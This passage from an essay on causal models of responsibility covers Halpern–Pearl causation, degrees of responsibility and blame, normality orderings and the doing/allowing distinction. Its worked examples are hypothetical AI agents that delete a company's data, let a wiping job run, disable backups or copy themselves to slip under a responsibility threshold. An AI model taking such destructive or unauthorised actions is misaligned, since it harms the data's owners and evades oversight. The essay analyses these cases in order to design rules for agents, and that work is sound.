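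Halpern proves that causes under this version are always single events. The version matches the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition on every example in the paper that introduced that definition, but the two can disagree elsewhere. Suppose officials would call off an election in a storm, but the weather is fine and a citizen votes for the winner. No set of votes guarantees a victory in every context, since some contexts include a storm, so the victory has no cause under the repaired test. The double deletion could likewise have no cause if the server sometimes rejects delete commands. Halpern's remedy is to require sufficiency only across a set of contexts, which the modeller must also choose.

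### Degree of responsibility

Once parts count as causes, a yes-or-no test gives the same answer for an agent that deletes data alone and an agent that deletes them together with a hundred others. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes or no with a number from 0 to 1. An event that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. A cause has a degree of

1 / (*k* + 1)

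where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that we must change before the outcome depends on the event.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so *k* = 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others must switch before any one supporter's vote can change the result, so *k* = 5 and each has a degree of 1/6. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree is 1/501. In the double deletion, one other command must change, so each agent has a degree of 1/2. The lightning and the match also have a degree of 1/2 each in the dry forest, and a degree of 1 each in the wet forest.

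Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". Engineers can use the same number to measure redundancy. If a program must reach a certain state at least once and reaches it three times, each occasion has a degree of 1/3, and the program would still meet the requirement if any two of them were removed.

The modified definition doesn't allow changes to variables outside the cause, so it needs a different count. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) defines the degree of responsibility as 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of variables in the cause plus the number of frozen variables. If several causes or witnesses are available, we use the smallest *k*. In the 11–0 vote, any six votes form a minimal cause, so each voter again has a degree of 1/6. If a plan fails because nobody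 performed any of its *n* tasks, each omission has a degree of 1/*n*.

Suzy's stone broke the bottle just before Billy's would have, and the two counts give her different degrees of responsibility because only the newer one includes variables that we hold at their actual values. Under the older count, we hold Billy's throw and his failure to hit at their actual values and change only Suzy's throw, so *k* = 0 and her degree is 1. Under the newer count, the cause is one variable and the witness holds another fixed (*BH*, whether Billy's stone hits), so her degree is 1/2.

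Chockler and Halpern also reach 1/2 another way. They consider ruling out the situation in which Billy throws with perfect aim and misses an intact bottle. We must then suppose that he doesn't throw, which is one change. On this reading, the number is lower because a backup cause was available.

The table applies both counts to the lost data.

| Variant | Event | Older count | Newer count |
|---|---|---|---|
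| 1. Early deletion | Agent's command | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1. Early deletion | Scheduled job | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Double deletion | Each agent's command | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3. Uncancelled job | Agent's failure to cancel | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Disabled backups | Agent's turning them off | 1 | 1 |

One clear benefit of including frozen variables is that the degree can stay the same when we add variables to a model of the same event. Adding *OnlyA*, *OnlyB* and *Both* to the double deletion turned the agent's command from part of a cause into a full cause. Its degree under the newer count stays at 1/2, because one variable in the cause and one frozen variable again make two. Under the older count, it rises from 1/2 to 1.

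But the newer count can also give numbers that are far too low. Suppose ten separate jobs, instead of one, were set to wipe the data at 10:05. To show that the loss depended on the agent's command, we must freeze the fact that each of the ten wiped nothing, so the agent's degree is 1/11. The agent still did all the damage, and ten jobs that did nothing don't seem like a good reason to reduce its responsibility so much, so the older count works better for preemption.

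Both counts rank the agent's conduct differently from how most people would. An agent that fails to cancel a job has a degree of responsibility of 1, while an agent that joins in deleting the data has a degree of 1/2. The degree measures how much the outcome depended on the agent's choice, whether to act or to do nothing.

### Degree of blame

A degree of responsibility assumes that we know the model and the context. An agent that is about to act knows neither for certain. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect, given what it believes:

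blame = Σ Pr(*M*, *u*) × dr(*M*, *u*)

The sum covers every combination of model *M* and context *u* that the agent considers possible before it acts. Pr is the probability the agent assigns to each combination, and dr is the degree of responsibility its action would have in that combination.

They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. All ten fire, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks there is a one in ten chance that his rifle is live, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who wrongly felt certain that he had the live bullets would have a degree of blame of 1 and responsibility of 0.

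An agent can run the same calculation on a command that it has not yet sent. Suppose it considers four situations equally likely:

| Situation before the command | Degree of responsibility for the loss |
|---|---|
| The data are already gone | 0 |
| A second agent is about to send the same command at the same moment | 1/2 |
| A scheduled job will wipe the data five minutes later | 1 |
| Nothing else threatens the data | 1 |

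The agent's degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5/8. Chockler and Halpern obtain the same figure for Suzy, who throws a rock at a bottle without knowing whether Billy has already broken it, will hit it at the same moment, will throw too late or will not throw at all. With the newer count, the third term becomes 1/2 and the degree of blame falls to 1/2.

The result also depends on when we calculate it. In another of their examples, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. We can take these figures to mean that 20% of people would catch the cold anyway, 10% would catch it only because of the spray, and 70% would not catch it at all. Before anyone is ill, Joe's degree of blame is 0.1. Once his neighbour Glenn has a cold, we know that Glenn is not in the 70%, so Joe's degree of blame rises to 10/30, or 1/3. If a cold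 costs $300, that suggests damages of $100. Halpern recommends using the earlier probabilities when deciding whether to act and the later ones when judging what happened. An agent's own check and a later investigation may therefore give different numbers and both be correct.

It is harder to decide whose beliefs should go into the sum. For example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, the degree of blame based on the doctor's own beliefs is 0. But a lawyer would argue that the danger was well documented and that a competent doctor would have measured the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame is high if the sum uses the beliefs that a competent doctor would have had.

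The same argument applies to an AI agent that deletes a folder without checking whether it contains the only copy of some files. If the agent may use whatever beliefs it has, ignorance keeps its degree of blame low. Its designers could instead require it to use the beliefs it would have had after a reasonable check.

Someone can also be to blame for an outcome they turn out not to have caused. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river, and the fish die. If 80 kg was enough to kill them, the modified definition makes only the larger discharge a cause, since the fish would have died without the smaller one. But the smaller polluter might have thought it equally likely that the other company would dump 0, 50 or 100 kg. If the other company had dumped 50 kg, the fish would have died, but they would have survived without the smaller polluter's 60 kg.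 The smaller polluter's degree of responsibility is 1 in that situation and 0 in the other two, so its degree of blame is 1/3.

### Degrees of responsibility are not shares

The degrees for one outcome need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, the six supporters' degrees total 6, and in the 11–0 election the degrees total 11/6. This is a problem if we want to divide a bill. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) uses a different measure for that purpose. For a lung cancer patient who smoked and worked with asbestos, the method averages over the ways the two exposures could have produced the disease. It assigns the rest to background factors such as genes and age, so the three shares always sum to 1.

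A restriction on an agent's conduct doesn't require dividing responsibility into shares. Even courts don't always divide it. Chockler and Halpern point out that, under a standard principle of American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and Billy has no money, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

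The law has good reason not to reduce each party's responsibility as the number of sufficient causes grows, and the reason is stronger for software that can copy itself. Suppose a designer permits any action with a degree of responsibility below 0.1. If eleven copies of an agent send the delete command together, each has a degree of 1/11, or about 0.09, so the rule permits all eleven commands. Under a variant Halpern mentions, 1/2^*k*, with *k* = 10 here, each copy's degree would be only 1/1,024. The model should therefore include the instruction that started the copies, which has a degree of 1 because no copy would have sent the command without it.

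Counting variables also ignores their size. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support the winner. If the larger voter can split its votes, a 4–4 split would make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had 1,000. Halpern suggests counting how many of the possible changes would make the smaller voter decisive. In the first example, three of the larger voter's eight alternative splits would do so, which gives 3/8. Some experiments suggest people also consider how many changes would make a cause decisive.

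Chockler and Halpern propose weights for cases like these. An event's degree of responsibility becomes its own weight divided by the sum of its weight and the weights of the other variables that must change. Their example is a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give both people an unweighted degree of 1/2, but under their own definition it should be 1, since the porch would have held without either load. Weighting leaves both degrees at 1, because no other variable has to change. The formula does work for a weaker porch that either load alone would have broken, giving the person who dumped 900 pounds a degree of 900/1,000 = 0.9 and the other person 0.1.

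### Weighting by probability

Counting changes does not account for how likely each change is. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who each drop a lit match near a petrol station. One stands beside the pump. The other is two hundred feet away, but the match sets fire to a passing squirrel's tail, and the squirrel runs to the station and starts the blaze. Both matches are causes, although the second person seems less responsible.

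Their measure, probabilistic causal impact, takes a weighted average over possible witnesses instead of checking whether one exists. They test it on an invented bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. A man with bad credit would also have been refused, so her gender fails the but-for test. But if we freeze the fact that she did not fail a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan. Changing her credit score never gets her the loan, whichever variables we freeze. Their measure ranks her gender above her credit when it includes frozen variables, but wrongly reverses the order without them.

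Under stated conditions, the score is provably positive exactly when the event is an actual cause, but its size depends on weights that the analyst chooses. In the early deletion, the witness is a situation in which the data are intact at 10:05 but the job wipes nothing. Suppose we weight this witness by how often the job fails, say one run in 20, and give the rest of the weight to freezing nothing. Removing the agent's command then saves the data in situations that carry only 5% of the weight. The more reliable the job, the less responsible the agent would appear for damage that it did alone. Weights based on likelihood suit the squirrel case, where the match led to the fire only by a fluke, better than they suit preemption.

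Another proposal bases responsibility on how much each agent raised the probability of the outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers two cars that fail to brake before a crash. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. The method divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages the difference each participant makes by joining the group, across all possible joining orders.

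Suppose that the crash would not have happened if either car had stopped, and that the two chances are independent. The probability of a crash is then 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both brake, 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first brakes, and 1 if neither does. The first car's failure to brake adds 0.48 if the second car brakes and 0.8 if it doesn't, an average of 0.64. The second car's failure adds 0.08 if the first car brakes and 0.4 if it doesn't, an average of 0.24. The two averages sum to 0.88, which is how much the two failures together raised the probability of a crash.

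### Weighting by distance

Some changes are small and others are large. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, replace the count with 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between what happened and the nearest situation in which the outcome changes. They apply it to a simulated self-driving car that crashes on a track with obstacles. Removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so by counting, all five have a degree of 1. Yaacov and colleagues instead look for the smallest shift in the obstacles' positions that would have prevented it, and estimate the degrees from 200 random variations:

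| Obstacle | By counting | By distance | Needed to reproduce the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | Yes |

Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 together reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, but no smaller group of them does. The distance measure ranks these three highest. Obstacle 8's value of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, while a value of 0.36 corresponds to about 1.78, so a much smaller shift would have prevented the crash if it involved obstacle 8 than if it involved an obstacle valued at 0.36.

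Across two driving simulators and scenes with 10 to 14 obstacles, ranking by distance found explanations in fewer simulation runs than ranking by counting. This is evidence that the measure helps engineers find what went wrong, but it doesn't show that the measure matches moral responsibility. The measure also adds nothing when every variable is yes or no, as in the four variants of the lost data. To use it for an agent's deletions, a company would first have to choose a scale that settles, for example, whether delaying a deletion by an hour is a larger change than sparing one folder.

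## Telling doing harm from allowing it

An agent that watches a scheduled job wipe the data and does not cancel it has caused the loss under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Halpern accepts that omissions can be causes. In one of his examples, Billy's doctor forgets to treat him in hospital on Monday, and Halpern finds it reasonable to call this omission a cause of Billy's being sick on Tuesday. But 99 other doctors at the hospital could have treated him. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all hundred omissions are causes.

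A company with a hundred agents that can cancel jobs is in the same position. If *C*ᵢ is 1 when agent *i* cancels the job, the equation is

*L* = min(*J*, 1 − *C*₁, …, 1 − *C*₁₀₀)

Changing any one *C*ᵢ saves the data, so each agent is a but-for cause of the loss. A restriction against causing data loss would then require every agent to stop every harmful job it can. We could leave 99 of the agents out of the model, but then we would be deciding who is responsible by our choice of variables.

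The equations alone can't distinguish an agent that leaves a job alone from an arsonist, so we must add something to the model. Let *N* be 1 if the agent leaves the job alone. The equation for the uncancelled job is then *L* = min(*J*, *N*), which has the same form as the equation for the wet forest, where the fire needed both the lightning and the arsonist's match. Without the variable *K*, the equation for the disabled backups is *L* = min(*F*, *O*), which also has this form. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) call this the problem of isomorphism, in which people judge two situations differently although their equations match.

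### Comparing the action with doing nothing

The simplest addition is to mark one value of each action variable as doing nothing. Call this value *x*₀. The agent did harm if *X* = *x* is a cause of the loss, or part of one, and

*x* ≠ *x*₀ and *x′* = *x*₀

where *x′* is the alternative that we use in the causal test. With the uncancelled job, the agent did nothing, so it only allowed the loss. With the disabled backups, it acted, and the data would have survived if it had done nothing, so it did harm. The early and double deletions also count as doing harm.

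Fixing *x′* also prevents the early deletion from becoming a but-for cause just because the agent has a third option, to leave the data alone and cancel the job. A planner can apply the same comparison to a whole plan by replacing some of the plan's actions with doing nothing.

Philosophers have tried similar tests. Under one of them, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Shelly Kagan, in which a king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, yet the king only let him die. In Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample, an SS officer, Franz, tortures someone to death. Had Franz stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, but Franz still killed the victim.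 The test with *x*₀ handles both cases. If the king exists but does nothing, his brother still starves, so the test does not count the king as doing harm. Franz counts as a cause when we hold fixed the fact that Hans did not torture the victim.

It is harder to say what counts as doing nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath has acted or merely not breathed. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up usually spoils the performance, rather than merely allowing someone else to spoil it. The same problem arises in software. Suppose an agent that has been copying new orders to a second disk every hour stops making the copies. Stopping is an omission if doing nothing means sending no commands, but an act if it means carrying on with the routine. A designer must therefore define *x*₀ before the agent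 starts work.

The test also needs to cover what the agent did earlier. Suppose the agent schedules a harmful job on Monday and lets it run on Tuesday. Scheduling the job counts as doing harm, provided the model has a variable for it, even though letting it run does not. Jason Hanna's example of a poisoner suggests how strong the agent's duty to prevent the harm is. Someone has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. Intuitively, she must give the warning even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, but she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver it. By analogy, an agent should cancel its own harmful job before it stops other people's, but should not destroy someone else's data to cancel it.

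### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Another approach is to let an omission count only when people expected the agent to act or when it had a duty to. Halpern and Hitchcock do this with a normality ordering, a ranking of possible situations by how typical or expected they are. They call a complete assignment of values to the model's variables a world, and write *s* ⪰ *s′* if world *s* is at least as normal as world *s′*. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable. They then add a clause to AC2:

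*s*(*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*) ⪰ *s*(actual)

The hypothetical situation that makes the event a cause must be at least as normal as what actually happened. Requiring it to be more normal would be too strict. Halpern points out that under that rule, nobody's vote would be a cause of the victory in a 6–5 election if all voting patterns are equally normal.

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that people imagine undoing the exceptional parts of a story more readily than the routine ones. In Halpern's example, a man leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of heavy traffic. We blame the traffic, although he would also have been on time if he had left at 5:20.

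Halpern and Hitchcock apply the ordering to a neighbour who does not water a homeowner's flowers during a hot spell. The flowers die if the weather is hot and nobody waters them, so the equation is the same as for the uncancelled job. Philosophers hold four views about such omissions, and each corresponds to a different ranking. The table applies them to the lost data. The data survive in the "no job" world because there is no job, and in the "cancelled" world because the job is cancelled. In the "actual" world, the job runs.

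| View of omissions | Held by | Ranking | Did the agent's omission cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Beebee, Moore | no job ≻ actual ≻ cancelled | No |
| Always causes | Lewis, Schaffer | no job ≡ cancelled ⪰ actual | Yes, as much as the job did |
| Causes of a secondary kind | Dowe, Hall | no job ≻ cancelled ⪰ actual | Yes, but less than the job did |
| Causes if there was a duty to act | McGrath | cancelled ⪰ actual only if the agent had the duty | Depends on the agent's duties |

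Sarah McGrath's view suits a company with many agents because it can single out the one responsible for the job. Halpern shows how with the hundred doctors. He gives each world a rank, where a higher number means less normal:

- Rank 0: Billy has no assigned doctor, and nobody treats him.
- Rank 1: One doctor has the case and treats him.
- Rank 2: One doctor has the case, and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: One doctor has the case, and a different doctor treats him.

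The actual world has rank 2. The clause allows the rank 1 world needed to make the assigned doctor a cause, but excludes the rank 3 world needed to make any other doctor a cause. Similarly, if one agent's job is to check scheduled deletions and it ignores one, that agent causes the loss and the other 99 do not. In the case of the disabled backups, the agent is a cause if company policy is to keep backups on, because a world with backups is then at least as normal as the actual one.

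The ordering also lets us grade causes by comparing their most normal witnesses. Halpern and Hitchcock use this to explain an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. In the story they gave people, a receptionist lets administrative assistants take her pens but forbids professors to. One of each takes a pen, and she has none left when she needs to write down a message. Either could have prevented the problem by leaving a pen. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the claim that the assistant did. A later team repeated the experiment and found a smaller difference in the same direction.

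But the clause applies to actions as well as omissions, and this creates two problems for a rule against harm. One is that the rule does not cover harm done by routine actions. Suppose a cleanup agent deletes old files every night, and one night they include the only copy of a contract. A night without deletions would be less normal than what happened, so under the clause the agent's deletion is not a cause of the loss.

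The early deletion might also not count as doing harm. The witness for harm is a world in which the agent leaves the data intact and the scheduled job fails to delete them. This world is more normal than the actual one in that the agent behaves properly, but less normal in that the job fails, since Halpern and Hitchcock normally treat a broken equation as atypical. Unless we add that an unauthorised deletion is more abnormal than a failed job, the two worlds are incomparable and the agent does not count as doing harm.

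A designer can avoid both problems by applying the clause only to omissions. The agent is then responsible for any loss it caused by acting, but it is responsible for a loss it caused by not acting only if acting would have been at least as normal as not acting.

### The antidote that nobody needed

Normality can also stop an agent taking credit for preventing a harm that never threatened. An assassin has poison but changes his mind and does not use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim survives. Let *P* be 1 if there is poison in the coffee, *B* be 1 if there is antidote and *V* be 1 if the victim survives:

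*V* = max(1 − *P*, *B*)

Here *P* = 0 and *B* = 1, so either the assassin's restraint or the antidote would have been enough for survival. The equation has the same form as the one for the dry forest, and under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions the antidote is a cause of the survival. Under the modified definition, Halpern finds that the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. The bodyguard would still have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the survival, even though the person was in no danger.

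We can credit the bodyguard only by imagining a world with poison and no antidote. Both poison and antidote are atypical in coffee, so the imagined world is less normal than the actual one in one respect and more normal in another. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, and the clause excludes the imagined one. This is why Halpern and Hitchcock allow incomparable worlds. If every pair had to be ranked, we would have to call coffee with only antidote more normal than coffee with only poison, which they find less natural.

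We can also reach this verdict without normality by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison:

*PN* = min(*P*, *B*)
*V* = max(1 − *P*, *PN*)

Nothing was neutralised, so *PN* = 0. If we hold that fact fixed and add poison, the victim dies, so the assassin's restraint is by itself a full cause of the victim's survival, and the antidote is not part of any cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this treatment arguably preferable. For a software agent, it has the advantage that a log can record whether a safeguard ever stopped anything. Under this treatment, an agent that makes a spare copy of a database does not count as having saved the data if no disk fails.

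The normality clause can also deny deserved credit. Suppose a company always keeps backups, a disk fails, and the backups save the data. A world without the backups would be less normal than the actual one, so under the clause they did not cause the data to survive. A referee raised the general worry that a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people use the concept of actual causation selectively, and that this is part of what makes it useful. Their reply is a fair account of why people don't mention oxygen when explaining a fire, but it is a poor reason to ignore the backups when deciding whether to keep paying for them.

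### Does normality assume the duties it should supply?

The normality ordering depends on a choice of norms. The agent's failure to cancel a harmful job counts as a cause if the agent had a duty to cancel it, and not otherwise. This makes the test circular when we use it to decide whether the agent did wrong, because we must already know what the agent should have done before we can say what it caused.

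Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that norms make actual causation value-laden. They argue that this is no defect, because people use judgements of actual causation mainly to assign responsibility and to decide what to correct. But we must be able to apply the norm before we make the causal judgement. In the pen experiment, we can tell from the department's policy who broke a rule without asking who caused the problem. A norm such as "don't cause problems" would be useless, because we would need to know what the professor had caused before we could tell whether the professor had broken it.

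"Do no harm" is a norm of this kind, so it can't provide its own normality ordering. An agent needs a separate list of duties, such as "check every scheduled deletion before it runs". Halpern mentions similar sources of norms in the law, including safety legislation, contract terms and the reasonable person standard. If a seat belt breaks in a crash, for example, we may blame the belt if it was weaker than the law required, and the circumstances of the crash otherwise. An auditor can likewise include a variable for an omission only where someone had a duty to act.

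With such a list, the test is not circular, but it can only show which agent neglected its duty and whether the neglect led to the loss. Designers would still have to decide which duties to assign. This approach also gives up the guarantee in Anthropic's constitution that refusing to act satisfies every prohibition, since an agent could now breach one by neglecting a duty.

Ranking worlds by normality also leaves more room for manipulation. Halpern concedes that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. Statistical norms are especially easy to exploit. Jonathan Livengood asked about a neighbour who agrees to water a homeowner's flowers but is known to be unreliable. If normal means what usually happens, neglect is normal for this neighbour, who could escape responsibility by building a reputation for negligence. Halpern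 and Hitchcock suspect that people would shift some of the blame to the homeowner, though the neighbour may be no less culpable. An AI agent that often ignores its alerts should not be excused for ignoring the next one, so the modeller should base the ordering on the agent's duties rather than its usual behaviour.

### Production and dependence

Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes two kinds of causation, dependence and production. The but-for test detects dependence. An event produces another if it helps to bring it about, as when a stone breaks a bottle. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (2014), which expresses Hall's ideas in a formal causal language, attributes to him the claim that no single definition can cover all the cases in which people see causation.

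Production is harder to define. De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, quote Hall's view that counterfactuals suit dependence perfectly, whereas production needs a different analysis. A rough test for causal models is to let 0 stand for the absence of an event and look for a chain

*X* = *Z*₀ → *Z*₁ → … → *Z*ₙ = *L*

in which each event is a cause of the next, or part of one, and no variable has the value 0. An action does harm if it is a cause of the loss, or part of one, and such a chain connects them.

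In the early deletion, the chain is *A* = 1, *WA* = 1, *L* = 1, so the agent produced the loss. With the uncancelled job, the chain would have to start from *C* = 0, which is an absence, so the job produced the loss and the agent only allowed it. With the disabled backups, the chain runs from *O* = 1 through *K* = 0 to *L* = 1. Because *K* = 0 is the absence of a backup, the disk failure produced the loss, not the agent.

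This test doesn't need a list of duties, but its result depends on how finely we describe the process. If we leave out *K*, turning off the backups leads straight to the loss, so the agent produced it. Adding detail creates the opposite problem. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet by removing a barrier, so in a sufficiently detailed model, a gunman would only allow a death. Many computers likewise delete a file by removing the record of where it is stored, which lets later files overwrite it. If a missing link always excuses the agent, even an ordinary delete command might not count as doing harm.

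Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, offers a way to be more selective about which cases of double prevention count as causation. In double prevention, one thing stops another from preventing something, as when an agent removes a safeguard. Skow argues that stopping a preventer before it has begun to prevent anything is not causation, and that the standard arguments against counting double prevention as causation apply only to such cases. If the agent turns off backups while the disk is healthy, the backups have not yet prevented any loss, so on Skow's view turning them off does not cause a later loss. If the agent removes a lock that is already blocking a deletion job, Skow's argument gives no reason to excuse it.

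### Sequences, options and ownership

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot held that an agent does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by failing to stop the sequence or by "enabling" it, which means removing a barrier that would have stopped it. On this account, the agent allows the loss in both the case of the uncancelled job and the case of the disabled backups.

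Bennett instead compares what the agent did with everything else it could have done. In simplified form, an agent does harm if

(number of options that avoid the harm) / (number of all options) > 1/2

Suppose the agent can send any of 50 commands or none. Only one of these 51 options cancels the job, so an agent that doesn't cancel it allows the loss. In the backup case, 50 of the 51 options would have left the backups on, so turning them off counts as doing harm. But the result depends on how we count the options. If a developer added 60 more commands that each cancelled the job, 61 of the 111 options would save the data, and the same omission would count as doing harm.

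Quinn attacked Bennett's account with two cases about a man called Henry. In the first, dust will settle and set off a bomb that kills Bill unless Henry moves. Nearly every movement would save Bill, so on Bennett's account Henry kills him by keeping still. In the second, any movement will set off the bomb. Nearly all of Henry's options then lead to Bill's death, so if Henry waves an arm and sets off the bomb, on Bennett's account he merely allows Bill to die. Both verdicts seem backwards. Bennett replied that people wrongly assume that keeping still is always allowing. Someone who is sitting on another person's chest and stays there until that person suffocates has killed them by keeping still.

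Jeff McMahan's account concerns the removal of barriers. Removing one counts as merely allowing harm if and only if

the agent provided the barrier, and the barrier either needs more from the agent to keep working or is not yet in operation.

McMahan's examples show why he cares who provided the barrier. In one, a firefighter puts a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy pulls it away. The enemy has killed the person. In another, you learn that your accountant is about to give away a tenth of your income to save people in a distant village, and you phone to stop the payment. People will die because you acted, but it seems that you have only let them die.

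Fiona Woollard explains the difference by ownership. She holds that an agent does harm if its behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm. The absence of a barrier is normally a background condition rather than part of that sequence, but it becomes part of it in special circumstances, such as when the barrier belonged to the victim. On both McMahan's and Woollard's accounts, whether disabling the backups counts as doing harm depends on whose backups they were.

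### Turning off a backup

The table applies these accounts to four versions of the case. In each, the agent switches off or deletes the only spare copy, and the company loses its data because the disk has already failed or fails later. We assume for now that a copy the agent makes belongs to the agent.

| What the agent removes | Foot | McMahan | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's backups, before the disk fails | Allowing | Doing | Doing |
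| The agent's own copy, which it must refresh every hour, before the disk fails | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| The agent's own finished copy, before the disk fails | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| The agent's own finished copy, while the company is restoring its data from it | Allowing | Doing | Allowing |

Foot's account is the least suitable for an agent with access to a company's servers, because the agent could remove every safeguard and still count as having done no harm. Samuel Rickless, who defends a view of this kind, argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement about the net, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five other people would only be allowing a death. But that explanation doesn't apply to an agent that turns off the backups to save storage costs, since it acts without malice. Comparing the agent's action with doing nothing would make every row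 of the table count as doing harm, which seems too strict for the hourly copy. An agent that volunteers to make extra copies should be able to stop without being responsible for the next disk failure. Otherwise, designers would have a reason never to let it volunteer.

Judging by ownership gives better verdicts, but it is unclear what an AI agent owns. It normally works in the company's accounts, on storage the company pays for. If everything it makes belongs to the company, all four versions count as doing harm under Woollard's account. A designer who wants the agent to be free to withdraw its own help would have to state which copies are temporary and when the agent may delete them.

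Some philosophers put safeguard removal in a third category, enabling harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. Their experiments with Matthew Lindauer suggest that people also treat enabling as a separate category. A rule for agents could reflect this ranking by forbidding deletion outright and requiring a person's approval before the agent turns off a safeguard.

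Legal ideas of causation would be less helpful here. If Anne carelessly spills petrol, the law treats her as a cause of the fire when Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, but not when he throws the cigarette maliciously. Halpern notes that a normality ordering can reproduce this doctrine of intervening causes. Under this doctrine, an agent could turn off the backups and bear no responsibility if an intruder, rather than a faulty disk, destroyed the data. But backups exist partly to protect against intruders, so a rule for agents should not include this exception.

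### Does the distinction carry moral weight?

A consequentialist would consider most of this effort unnecessary. On this view, if the data are equally valuable and equally easy to save, an agent that leaves the job running is as much at fault as one that sends the delete command. The degree of responsibility of 1 for the uncancelled job would then be correct.

James Rachels argued that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, using two cases meant to differ only in that respect. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Rachels invites us to agree that Smith is no worse than Jones.

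The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies. Scott Hill denies that the cases are otherwise alike, because Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith could not simply let him die. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin drowning and kills him instead of letting him drown, and argues that this man is worse than both Smith and Jones. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are equivalent. If killing one of them could bring the boy back to life, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Kagan is himself a critic of the distinction, but he points out that a factor can matter in some cases and not in others, so one matched pair can't show that it never matters.

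Quinn's reply is the most useful for designing rules. He argues that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act, not how much blame an unjustified act deserves. It is easier to justify the police entering your home without permission than a neighbour doing so, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified entry by a neighbour. Similarly, it may take much more to justify killing than letting die, even if Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally wicked. A restriction on an agent also concerns justification, since it determines which reasons are strong enough to permit an action.

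Bennett thinks the distinction has no moral weight of its own. He suggests that people judge killing more harshly than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid killing someone than to save someone. When the two are equally difficult, he sees no moral difference. This is a serious challenge in the case of the lost data, because cancelling the job and deleting the data each take one command.

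Kamm describes a case that is hard to explain without the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track with five others. It seems clear that the bystander must not turn it, but either choice would be permissible if doing and allowing harm were morally equal. An AI agent that could save one customer's database by overwriting another of equal value is in a similar position, and most people would want it to leave both alone.

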